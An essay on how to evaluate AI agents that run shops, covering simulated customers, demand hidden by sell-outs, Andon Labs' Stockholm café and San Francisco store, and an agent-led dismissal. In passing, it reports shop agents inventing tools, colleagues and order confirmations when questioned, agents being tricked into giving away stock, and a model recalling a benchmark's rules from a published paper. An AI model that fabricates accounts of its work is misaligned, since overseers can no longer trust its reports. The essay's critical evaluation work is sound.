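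Evaluators may have to choose between a simulated customer that sounds more human and one that gives more realistic success rates, and a single index doesn't show this tradeoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but success rates with it as the customer differed from those with human customers by 0.081 on average, the same as the difference between groups of people. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference was 0.119. An evaluator who only needs a realistic success rate might reasonably prefer Claude, even though it sounds less human.

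The study also found that τ-bench's automatic score barely agrees with the judgements of the people who had acted as customers. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. The association between the two judgements was 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. They disagree partly because the software accepts only one final state of the database, even where another solution would serve the customer. But customers can't see the database and may not know the company's rules, and someone who gets a forbidden refund, or a free tungsten cube as one employee did from Claudius, will probably be pleased with the service. A shop test therefore needs to check the accounts as well as the customers' opinions.

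Language models were also poor substitutes for people in answering the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a question with only three possible answers. Its answers were also more favorable than people's about using the agent again, but slightly less favorable about whether the task had succeeded.

### Do simulated customers raise or lower the score?

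In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them, about 14 percentage points above the human figure. If the 495 human conversations were independent, chance could shift the human figure by roughly four points either way, so chance alone would not explain the largest gaps. The true gap may be wider still, because real shops also serve careless customers, while the researchers used a GPT-5 judge to discard participants who had not played their role with reasonable effort.

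The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models than with human customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to their realism, and general-purpose models have some of the same trouble. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, reports that two reviewers found mistakes by the simulated customer in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. The mistakes made success impossible in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline conversations, so even a perfect agent would have failed about one in eight. *AURA* (2025) describes a smaller check of the original airline tasks, in which GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 conversations.

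A simulated average can look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The agent had already tried each task five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. This selection fixed the simulated average at 50%, close to the US participants' 45.2%. But on the tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, people succeeded 39.0% of the time, and on those with a 0% rate, they succeeded 30.8% of the time. The 60% result is better evidence of a mismatch than the 0% result, where any difference had to be upward, but it rests on three tasks.

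The causes of failure differed as well. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with humans. Human customers misunderstood their task, or did only part of it, far more often than simulated ones. A developer who studies only simulated failures will work on the agent's tool calls and may never find out that it's bad at helping a confused person.

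Even the choice of model to play the customer affects the agent's score. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. An evaluator who upgrades the simulated customer between two tests could easily mistake the resulting change in score for progress by the agent.

### Which real customers are representative?

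Everyone in these studies worked from a script, but the customers at Anthropic had none. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson said the agent performed worse there mainly because customers were free to interact with it, which "created all of these strange scenarios". His co-founder Backlund told Latent Space that "Humans are just out of distribution", meaning that they behave unlike anything in the agent's training or testing.

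A τ-bench participant can be curt or forgetful but can't decide to ask for something unusual, such as a tungsten cube. The studies measure differences in how people ask for things, while the founders were mostly describing what people asked for. The 14-point inflation is therefore a poor guide to the gap in an open shop, which could be much larger. To close that gap, simulated customers would need to make stranger requests as well as behave more realistically.

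Anthropic's staff may not be representative of ordinary shoppers. Petersson told Latent Space that the range of people at an AI lab was very narrow, and he thought the simulation was probably more realistic than a machine there.

Paid participants aren't an ideal standard either. They spend no money of their own, don't want the things they ask for, and have a reason to finish quickly. Results also vary with participants' backgrounds. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Its 50% success rate with simulated customers was therefore close to the first group's average but more than ten points above the second's. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures for the two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group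 had only 22 members. Differences between young adults in the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Andon Labs' reply to the objection about AI-company staff is that their tricks amount to free safety testing, though they make the test somewhat less realistic. This is a good reply if the purpose is to show that an agent can be tricked. One determined reporter is enough to show that forged board minutes can make an agent give away its stock, however rare such reporters are. But an estimate of profit depends heavily on how many customers try such tricks. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary customer brings in $1 and one who tries to trick the agent costs it $20 on average. If one customer in ten tries, the shop loses $1.10 per customer. If one in a hundred tries, it earns 79 cents per customer. An agent that loses money in an AI company's office could therefore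 make money in a launderette, where fewer customers would try to trick it.

An evaluator who recorded which customers were ordinary buyers and which were testers could recalculate the result for a different mix. That would be better than treating the office's balance as a forecast, but the new figure could still be wrong because customers affect each other. In the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, one reporter's persistence made the goods free for everyone.

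### Making simulated customers more realistic

The simplest fix is to give the simulator better instructions, but this can make the simulation worse. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the model showed less emotion than before. The User-Sim Index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with narrower instructions, such as limiting politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulator represented worst.

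Gul and colleagues first trained a small model to predict the user's side of real chatbot conversations. They then rewarded it for covering the whole request, stopping at the right time and fooling a detector trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the model soon learned to keep its messages within a narrow range of lengths that always passed, without becoming any more natural.

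In the UserLM-2.0 evaluation, a conversation counts as valid if it covers at least 80% of the request, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as copying out the instruction, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general-purpose model. Real conversations passed only 80.2% of the time, so the measure itself is imperfect. For requests with seven parts, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6%. It has also learned only from chatbot conversations, in which users don't cancel orders or argue with a shop.

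Simulated customers may sound human without producing the same results as real ones. In *PersonaForge* (2026), people judging 64 transcripts could not tell simulated users from real ones, and were right 51.6% of the time. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a test with simulated clothes shoppers, models fitted to human data resembled people more closely than models given only instructions, but a trained software detector still recognised them as simulated almost every time. Neither result shows whether an agent would sell as much to simulated shoppers as to real ones.

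Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested this more directly in *CUEing User Simulators*. Their system learns from about 170,000 recorded conversations and writes persona instructions for whatever model plays the customer. They compared the outcomes with 483 human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. With newly generated personas, the error in the success rate fell from 0.21 to 0.12 when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer. It hardly changed with GPT-5.4 mini (0.09 to 0.10) and grew from 0.21 to 0.32 with the small Llama 3.1 8B. A rival method made Gemini sound much more natural by one measure but increased its error to 0.34. Fitting simulated customers to recordings can therefore bring the success rate closer to the human one, but evaluators need to check the outcomes for each model.

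The check also has to cover agents that the recorded customers never met. Conversations with a competent shop agent don't show how customers would exploit a gullible one. *ConvApparel* trains simulators only on conversations with a good recommendation system, then tests them with a bad one. For comparing models, the most useful check is whether simulated users rank competing search systems in the same order as real users do, which *AutoSim* (2026) tests. If polite customers raise every agent's score by 14 points, the order stays the same, but if they raise the scores of gullible agents most, the order can change.

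Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. However, they tested only one agent with human participants, as did Seshadri and colleagues, and Kantharuban and Mueller did not test rankings either. These studies can show that a success rate is too high, but not whether simulated customers put the wrong agent first.

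## How can an agent be tested on information that nobody can collect in advance?

Every simulated customer starts with an instruction describing what it wants, but nobody has a list of what the people living around a real café want. Before a test, evaluators can prepare some of the facts that a shop agent needs but not others, and these two kinds of facts call for different kinds of tests.

Web pages, price lists and catalogues already exist as text, so an evaluator can copy them. A test of a web-browsing agent can use saved copies of sites, so every agent sees the same pages even if the originals change. The supplier listings in Business Arena are also copies, and Pan and colleagues let agents consult festival calendars and past Google search trends as well. They could not copy demand, because no listing records how many buyers would accept an offer that nobody has made. The designers therefore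 wrote rules for the arena's buyers to follow.

Other facts exist, but someone has to be there to notice them. In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages the business and human baristas serve the customers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that Mona had also bought a lot of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and they rotted. Anyone could have recorded in advance that the café had no stove, but only a person in the kitchen could report the state of the tomatoes on a given morning.

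A simulator can test whether an agent seeks out missing information by hiding a fact until the agent asks for it. In *STOCKTAKE*, a simulated electronics importer, Deb and Krishnan (2026) charge the agent $25 for an audit that reveals whether a supplier is in trouble. An audit that is guaranteed to be correct is still more reliable than a message from a busy barista in a real shop.

The hardest facts to test an agent on are those that its own choices create. If a café has always charged $5 for a coffee, there is no record of how many it would sell at $4, so someone has to charge $4 to find out. An evaluator can save a website in advance, including the pages behind links that the agent hasn't clicked yet. But an evaluator who filmed the street, counted everyone who walked past and kept every receipt still wouldn't know who would have come in if the café had been cheaper or had opened earlier.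 People also react to what happened before, so a customer who finds no sandwiches on Monday may go elsewhere on Tuesday.

### The café's opening hours

Petersson described a mistake of this kind in a 2026 talk. Andon Labs asked the café's agent, by then running on a GPT model, to justify its opening hours. The agent analysed its past sales and concluded that the current hours were best because it had no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times.

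The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* gives the listed opening hours as 11:00 to 17:00. If these still applied when Andon Labs asked, the records could not include any breakfast sales. Zero sales at eight in the morning can mean that nobody wanted coffee or that the shop was closed, and the agent mistook the closed shop for a lack of demand.

Nobody knows the right opening hours, so an evaluator can't mark the agent down for choosing the wrong ones. The evaluator can check whether the agent notices that it has no data for the hours when the café is closed, and whether it suggests a trial. The café might open at eight for a few weeks and compare the extra sales with the extra wages. One morning would not be enough, because few people would know about the new hours, and the poor sales would seem to confirm the original mistake.

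A simulator could include the same trap, but its designers would have to decide how many people want breakfast, so the agent would be trying to discover their guess about demand on the street.

### How hidden demand shrinks an order

Sales can also mislead a manager during opening hours. Suppose 15, 18, 25, 30 and 22 customers want a sandwich on the five days of every working week, an average of 22 a day. The café stocks 20 a day, so it sells 15, 18, 20, 20 and 20, an average of 18.6. A manager who mistakes this average for demand orders 19 a day the next week. Average sales fall to 18.0, so the manager orders 18 a day, and the average falls to 17.4.

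At 17 a day the average is 16.6, which rounds back to 17, so the decline stops there, five sandwiches below true demand. A manager who always rounded down would end at 15. The table also assumes that each sandwich costs the café $2, sells for $6 and is thrown away if unsold.

| Daily order | Average recorded sales | Customers turned away in the week | Profit for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16.6 | 27 | $328 |
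| 18 | 17.4 | 23 | $342 |
| 19 | 18.0 | 20 | $350 |
| 20 | 18.6 | 17 | $358 |
| 25 | 21.0 | 5 | $380 |
| 30 | 22.0 | 0 | $360 |

An ordinary sales record doesn't include the number of customers turned away. Without that number, stocking 17 sandwiches a day looks like careful management, because the café throws away only two a week.

Ordering the average is a plausible habit for a language model. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), an experiment on ordering decisions, the models' orders clustered around the average demand of 150, even when the profit margin made a different quantity better. The Stockholm café's sales record was also badly misleading on some days. According to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*, the agent kept getting the bread order wrong, so the café sometimes had no sandwiches to sell. If that happened on the busiest day of the invented week,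 average recorded sales with 20 in stock would drop from 18.6 to 14.6.

The first remedy is to record sell-outs. "Sold 20, then ran out" means that demand was at least 20, and a manager who sees this on three days out of five has a reason not to order less. The time of the sell-out gives more information. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, gave one of their agents this correction:

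estimated demand = sales × opening hours ÷ hours in stock

If the café opens for six hours and sells out of its 20 sandwiches after four, the estimate is 20 × 6 ÷ 4 = 30, which is the true figure for the busiest day. This works only if customers arrive at a steady rate. If a lunch rush emptied the shelf after two hours, the formula would give 60.

Shops cannot observe what customers would have bought from an empty shelf. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides hourly records of fresh food from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. The share of products out of stock rose from under 2% after the 6 a.m. restocking to 26% by 8 p.m. Forecasts that ignored the sell-outs underestimated demand by 7.37%, and filling in estimates of the missing demand first brought this error close to zero. To check these estimates, the researchers hid sales from hours when products were in stock,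 had the software estimate them and compared the results with the real figures. This check is sensible, but it assumes that the hours after a real sell-out resemble the hours they hid.

Even with better records, a shop still has to try larger orders to learn how much more it could sell. Without sell-out times, a café that always stocks 20 gets the same sales figures whether its busiest day would bring 30 customers or 300. In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) calculated how much a few trials help. They measured how much more a manager's order costs than the best order for someone who knows how demand varies, in the worst case across all patterns of demand up to a fixed maximum. When stock always stayed at the same level, even a good statistical method stopped improving after a few dozen observations. Replacing just one of 50 observations with a day of ample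 stock cut the worst-case extra cost by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

In the sandwich example, a trial week of ordering 30 a day earns $360, which is $2 more than a week of ordering 20, and reveals demand on all five days. The manager can then work out that the best fixed order is 25, which is above the average demand of 22 because a missed sale costs $4 in profit and a wasted sandwich only $2. The trial would be expensive for a product with a thin margin. Kumar and Mouchtaki also assume that demand keeps following the same pattern, but a real café would have to repeat its trials as the seasons and the neighbourhood change.

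### What agents do when demand is hidden

Many ordering tests leave this problem out. In all 1,320 ordering tasks in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, by Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), the agent learns the full demand even after the stock has run out. STOCKTAKE's weekly report also includes true demand. An agent could do well on either test and still fall into the sandwich spiral.

SMB Bench, a simulator built by Bansal and colleagues, hides demand from the agent. The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days and sells them to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. The agent's records show what it sold and how long each product was out of stock, but not which shoppers left with nothing. Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models, scoring 859 runs, and compared them with a fixed buying rule they wrote. The rule estimates demand from the last 14 days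 of sales, corrected for sell-outs, and orders enough to cover the delivery time plus a day and a half. It earned $6,412 on average, and only three models beat it. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749.

Nine of the models were examined more closely, and all nine bought less produce than the fixed rule, by 5% to 42%. Agents that mistake sales for demand would be expected to buy too little, but these agents' notes show that they often stocked far less than the demand they had forecast. In 107 of the 136 cases where an agent had written down its own forecast for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After seven days in a row without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase, but it was out of broccoli on nine of the next ten days.

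Bansal and colleagues also looked at 50 cases in which one of two OpenAI models had written that it should restock after a bad week. The models increased their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the planned orders placed, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. So an evaluator has to check an agent's next order as well as ask whether it understands that an empty shelf hides demand.

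The simulator also tests whether agents can discover how customers respond to them. Each business comes in versions that look identical on the first day. In one version, restaurants that receive too little food gradually order less, and in another they don't. The agent can protect a restaurant from shortfalls by paying about two and a half times the wholesale price for emergency supplies. Grok 4.7 found no evidence in eight days of records that shortfalls reduced later orders, and left the protection off in both versions. In the version where shortfalls did reduce orders, the unprotected restaurants' orders fell to 11–20% of their normal volume. The café agent similarly drew a conclusion from missing evidence.

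One run with Gemini 4 Argon went better. The agent had protected two restaurants on day 2 and left four unprotected. On day 10 it compared them and saw that only the unprotected ones had cut their orders, by roughly half. It protected those four that morning. Whether or not it had planned this as an experiment, the comparison gave it information that it could not have found in old records. A café manager could do something similar by changing the price of one kind of bun and leaving the others alone.

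Including the sell-out formula in an agent's instructions can also help. On one development business, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B made a profit on average with the formula, but lost $5,087 a quarter without it. Each condition had only twelve runs, and results varied widely. The agents in SMB Bench also had an accurate log of the hours each product was out of stock, which a café may not keep.

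### Scoring without knowing the best result

A simulator's developers can work out what a manager could have earned, as Andon Labs did for Vending-Bench 2. In SMB Bench, a program given complete information about the future earned $16,923 a quarter. A program that followed wholesalers' usual practices and was given only the information available to the agent earned $10,795.

Perfect foresight is a harsh standard. In the sandwich example, someone who knew each day's demand would order exactly 15, 18, 25, 30 and 22 and earn $440, while the best fixed order earns $380. The $60 difference comes from not knowing the future, so it doesn't show that the manager ordered badly. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents running a simulated supermarket with a program that has privileged information, and even the strongest agents do far worse than the program. Deb and Krishnan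 object that such a gap doesn't distinguish an agent that didn't know about a problem from one that knew and did nothing.

Their own reference program sees the same weekly reports as the agent and uses them to calculate how likely each hidden problem is. They score an agent's costs between that program and a simple rule that ignores all warning signs:

skill = (cost of simple rule − agent's cost) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program)

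If the simple rule costs $10,000, the reference program $6,000 and the agent $7,000, the agent's skill is 0.75, because it saves $3,000 of the $4,000 that the reference program saves. Four models noticed 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, but their skill ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two did worse than the simple rule, which ignored the warnings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the reference program is also given the exact probabilities built into the simulator, while the agents get only a description in words.

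The evaluator of a live café has none of this, and doesn't know the demand either. Evaluators usually compare the agent with a person or a simple rule instead. SMB Bench's fixed rule would suit a real shop, since it needs only recent sales, sell-out times, current stock and suppliers' prices. But only one manager can place the real order, so the rule's orders would have to be recorded without being placed.

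Hidden demand is again a problem when scoring orders on paper. If the café stocked 20 sandwiches and sold out, the evaluator can calculate what an order of 18 would have earned, but not an order of 25, because nobody knows whether anyone would have bought the other five. An evaluator who treats recorded sales as demand will count those five as waste and conclude that the more cautious manager was better. Paying for extra stock on a few randomly chosen days would help, but the evaluator would have to keep the effects of that intervention out of the agent's score. A barista could also note down everyone who asks for a sandwich after they sell out. This takes little effort, but it misses people who see the empty shelf and leave.

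### Answers that nobody could have memorised

One clear advantage of testing with live information is that a model can't have memorised it. A copied catalogue or a published set of tasks can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat a memorised answer instead of working it out. Nobody yet knows how many people will want a sandwich in Stockholm next Thursday, so that number can't be in the training data. A model may have learned that cafés are busier at lunchtime, but that is ordinary business knowledge that a good manager should have.

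Simulated tests need other protections against models learning them in advance. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that run shops, keeps its simulation engine and all of its evaluation tasks secret so that nobody can train on them. Outsiders can recompute a score from a run's exported accounts, but they can't run the test or examine how its simulated customers behave. STOCKTAKE can generate new sequences of events from new random seeds, which prevents a model from memorising a particular disruption. But the rules behind the events stay the same, and models can learn rules too. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the rules for customer behaviour in Vending-Bench from a published paper.

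Live data loses its advantage once somebody publishes the results. Petersson's talk about the opening hours is online with a transcript, so a future model that answers the same question correctly at the same café may be relying on a published account of the mistake. An evaluator would need to ask about something the café hasn't tried yet, such as opening on a public holiday, and then have the café try it to check the answer.

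## What can be learned from one real shop and its unplanned events?

An evaluator can plan a trial of new opening hours, but much of what happens in a real shop is unplanned and happens only once. Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, has had several such events. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent, Luna, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The company wanted a harder test than vending machines, according to a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. When the shop opened in April, SFist (2026) reported that the founders didn't expect it to make much money.

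Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the credit card. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shelves hold books, prints, games and many candles, which Bloomberg Law mentioned in the headline *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Human employees greet the customers and restock the shelves.

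Luna hired these employees itself through job advertisements and phone interviews. The founders told Good Morning America that they only watched. Some candidates understood AI well, and the founders had expected them to suit the job, but Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience.

Luna then left a gap in the staff schedule. SFist reported that it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. Claw Times, which also relies on Business Insider's reporting, puts the gap on the day after the grand opening and adds that Luna emailed employees asking if someone could come in. The reports disagree about the day, whereas a simulator would have logged the exact time.

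### The dismissal of a late employee

Luna had written an employee handbook six days before the hiring, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those days the employee was working alone, and the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no action that affected the employee's contract.

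The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Luna could still review it when told to, so the text was probably still stored but missing from what the model read each day. Agents in Vending-Bench have the same weakness, since a note only helps if the agent looks it up.

The company's staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that a staff member told Luna about previous warnings and Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. Luna agreed to a dismissal after further prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. To fill the job, Luna recommended someone who had missed the first interview, a choice the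 company thought hasty.

Luna agreed to a dismissal after its operators had hinted at one, so most headlines oversimplified when they announced that an AI had fired a human. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" suggests an answer, and Luna's first recommendation matched the handbook's first formal step. Petersson told reporters that a human manager would have acted much earlier. He is probably right, and Luna's leniency resembles the discounts Claudius gave at Anthropic, but nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison.

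### What one case can prove

One well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens. Andon Labs wrote that before August it was not sure current models would decide to fire someone. It now knows that at least one will, with enough prompting. The case also shows that an agent can write a sensible rule and then fail to apply it for months.

The order of events also suggests fixes. The harness could put the handbook into Luna's instructions, or compare every arrival with the schedule and report the total each week. A simulated test could reproduce the problem by giving the agent a rule on day 1 that it first needs on day 100.

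One shop can't show how often agents make this mistake. Luna managed only one persistently late employee, and a second agent on the same model might have opened the handbook after a week. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) links to an April SFist article whose headline accused Luna of paying female employees less. With about three employees, a difference in pay could result from bias, experience or how hard each person bargained. A shop of this size could not supply the evidence to separate these explanations, however long it stayed open. An evaluator could get that evidence by giving the model the same application a few hundred times and changing only the name.

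### How much does a quiet period prove?

Suppose the shop had gone 20 weeks without any scheduling mistake. This would not show that such mistakes are rare. If the chance of an incident is p in every week, and one week's result has no effect on another's, the chance of n clean weeks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

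upper bound on the weekly rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 weeks, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.861, so the bound is 1 − 0.861, or about 14%. An agent that made a scheduling mistake every seven weeks on average would still have about a 5% chance of going 20 weeks without one.

| Weeks without an incident | Upper bound on the weekly rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 156 (the whole lease) | 1.9% |
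| 299 | 1.0% |

A shop that ran for three years without an incident could still have an incident rate of 1.9% a week. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident in the following year is 63%, which few employers would accept for a serious incident such as an unlawful dismissal.

The formula assumes that the weeks are independent and that the rate stays the same. Neither assumption is safe at Andon Market. Once a handbook is forgotten, it stays forgotten until somebody mentions it, and an employee who came late last week will probably do so again. If weeks were clean or troubled in blocks of ten, 20 clean weeks would amount to only two observations, and the upper bound on the share of troubled blocks would be 78%.

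Once an incident has happened, the evaluator needs a different calculation. One dismissal in about 20 weeks gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 22% for the chance of a dismissal in any given week, which is too wide to be very useful. The interval also assumes that somebody decided in advance to count dismissals. If the evaluator instead picks the most striking event of the summer and then calculates its rate, the event will usually look more common than it is.

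### The balance and its causes

By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TIME's report, put the loss at almost $40,000 over five months and blamed questionable business decisions.

Rent alone came to $37,500 for five months, under a lease that Andon Labs, not Luna, chose and signed. Luna told Sherwood News that its sales had to cover rent, among other costs. If the reported loss includes rent, a shop that broke even on everything else would have lost nearly as much. A better manager might have sold enough to cover the rent too, but nobody knows whether a new brand could have done that at this address.

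The full title of the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the firing as "Leading to Financial Losses". One run cannot support that claim, because measuring the effect of the firing would require a second Andon Market in which the employee stayed. The shop had been losing money for months before the dismissal, and replacing someone who opened the shop late may even have reduced the losses.

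In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated SFGate's verdict that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, but it was still open in December. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December 2026, shows an unlabelled sum of $26,247.21 on the counter's iPad. If this is what remains of the original $100,000, the shop has used up nearly $74,000. It could also be another figure, such as total sales, but neither reading would show a profit.

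The same screen lists Claude Fable 5.2 as Luna's model. In April, SFist had named Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reports for August conflict, with Stan still naming Sonnet 4.6 and The Star naming Claude Opus 4.8. Luna has kept its name, but its model has changed at least once, so the balance reflects the work of more than one model. To credit or blame a particular model, an evaluator would need the date of each change and the value of the cash, stock and unpaid bills on that day.

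### How human help changes the result

Even if a single model had run the shop throughout, the results would reflect both Luna's work and that of its helpers. People stock the shelves, formally employ the staff and carry out dismissals. Luna told Sherwood News that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helps with certain things, but that the store's success or failure "is on me". The latter claim is hard to accept because the advisers prompted Luna's most important personnel decision.

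Every shop needs someone to fill the shelves, and an evaluator can easily account for this help by charging the agent for the hours worked. Anthropic did this in its first shop but let the agent ask questions for free, so good advice could raise the agent's profit without appearing in its accounts.

The value of a reminder from staff is hard to measure because it depends on when the agent would have noticed the problem without it. Suppose late openings cost a shop $80 a week in lost sales, and the staff mention this to the agent in week 20. If the agent would otherwise have noticed in week 30, the reminder was worth $800. If it would never have noticed in a three-year run, the reminder was worth almost $11,000. The shop's accounts would be the same in both cases, because they don't show what would have happened without the reminder.

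An intervention also cuts a measurement short, much as an empty shelf cuts short a measurement of demand. Andon Labs knows only that Luna tolerated the lateness at least until the first prompt, and cannot observe whether it would have acted a week later or never. The correct entry is "did not act before the staff intervened." Recording the date of the dismissal as Luna's reaction time would make Luna look faster than it was.

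Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other leading models and found that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This makes it less likely that the verdict was a quirk of one model. But if the replays included the operators' prompts, they could not show which models would have remembered the handbook without them. Running the same case with a neutral request, such as asking for a review of everyone's attendance, would help show how much the prompts' wording mattered.

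### What a report should record

A report on a live test should list each intervention with its reason and its likely effect on the score. For Andon Market, some of the entries might look like this:

| Intervention | Reason | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Employees restock shelves and greet customers | The agent has no body | Makes sales possible; subtract the wages |
| Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay | To protect the staff | May make hiring easier; limits how far the agent can cut costs |
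| Staff tell Luna to search for the handbook | Lateness had continued for months | Probably raises later sales; hides how long Luna would have waited |
| Staff ask if the employee is the right fit | The same | Makes a dismissal more likely; effect on profit unknown |
| People review and carry out the dismissal | To check a decision that affects someone's job | May prevent an expensive legal mistake |
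| Andon Labs changes Luna's model | For the operators to state | Unknown; report the periods separately |

The exact wording of any help people give the agent matters, because "review the attendance records" and "is this person the right fit?" give it different amounts of help. It also matters whether the agent asked, because recognising a problem and seeking advice shows some judgment that needing a warning does not. If someone reviews the agent's emails before they go out, the log should include the drafts that person stopped and how many passed unchanged. Otherwise it will contain only emails that got through review, and readers will credit their quality to the agent.

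Operators also influence the result by how long they wait before stepping in. Andon Labs' staff watched an employee arrive late for months and then gave Luna several prompts. Another team might have spoken up after the third late arrival or stayed silent until the lease ended, and the same agent would have looked very different. Operators could decide before the test when they will step in, for instance only to prevent harm or lawbreaking, and record each time they break that rule.

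People who work with the agent can also keep a record of what it does. Willison reports that the baristas at the Stockholm café displayed the agent's strange purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. The shelf records memorable mistakes, but a useful log would also include ordinary orders, so that people could calculate what share of all orders went wrong.

### Is the shop research or publicity?

Barmann sees "no clear purpose" for Andon Market beyond marketing the company behind it. He thinks the humans seem to have led Luna to the dismissal, but allows that the stunt may be an early sign of what ordinary businesses will do. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, wanted logs that separated human decisions from the agent's.

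The reply came in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Examples from that week include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. The post is weak evidence, because other shop agents have invented tools, colleagues and order confirmations when people questioned them, and a count of routine decisions is little help in judging who made the important ones. The log that the commenters asked for would be better evidence.

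The founders defend the shop on different grounds. Petersson told Good Morning America that they want to show early on what current models can do, not that AI should run every store. Backlund told NBC News that he wanted people to see an AI hire and manage humans and "form an opinion" about whether they want that future. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson also worries that Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, contains nothing about AIs as employers.

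This is a reasonable defence of a demonstration. An agent that loses its own attendance rules can start a useful public argument even if nobody knows how common the problem is. But the defence doesn't address the complaint about scientific value, because measuring how often an agent fails requires records of uneventful weeks too. Newspapers won't report a week in which Luna scheduled everyone correctly and ordered a reasonable number of candles. Without a count of such weeks, nobody can calculate an error rate from the published mistakes. Andon Labs could answer much of the criticism by publishing a weekly record of sales, costs, incidents and interventions, including the weeks in which nothing happened.

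### What operators owe to staff and customers

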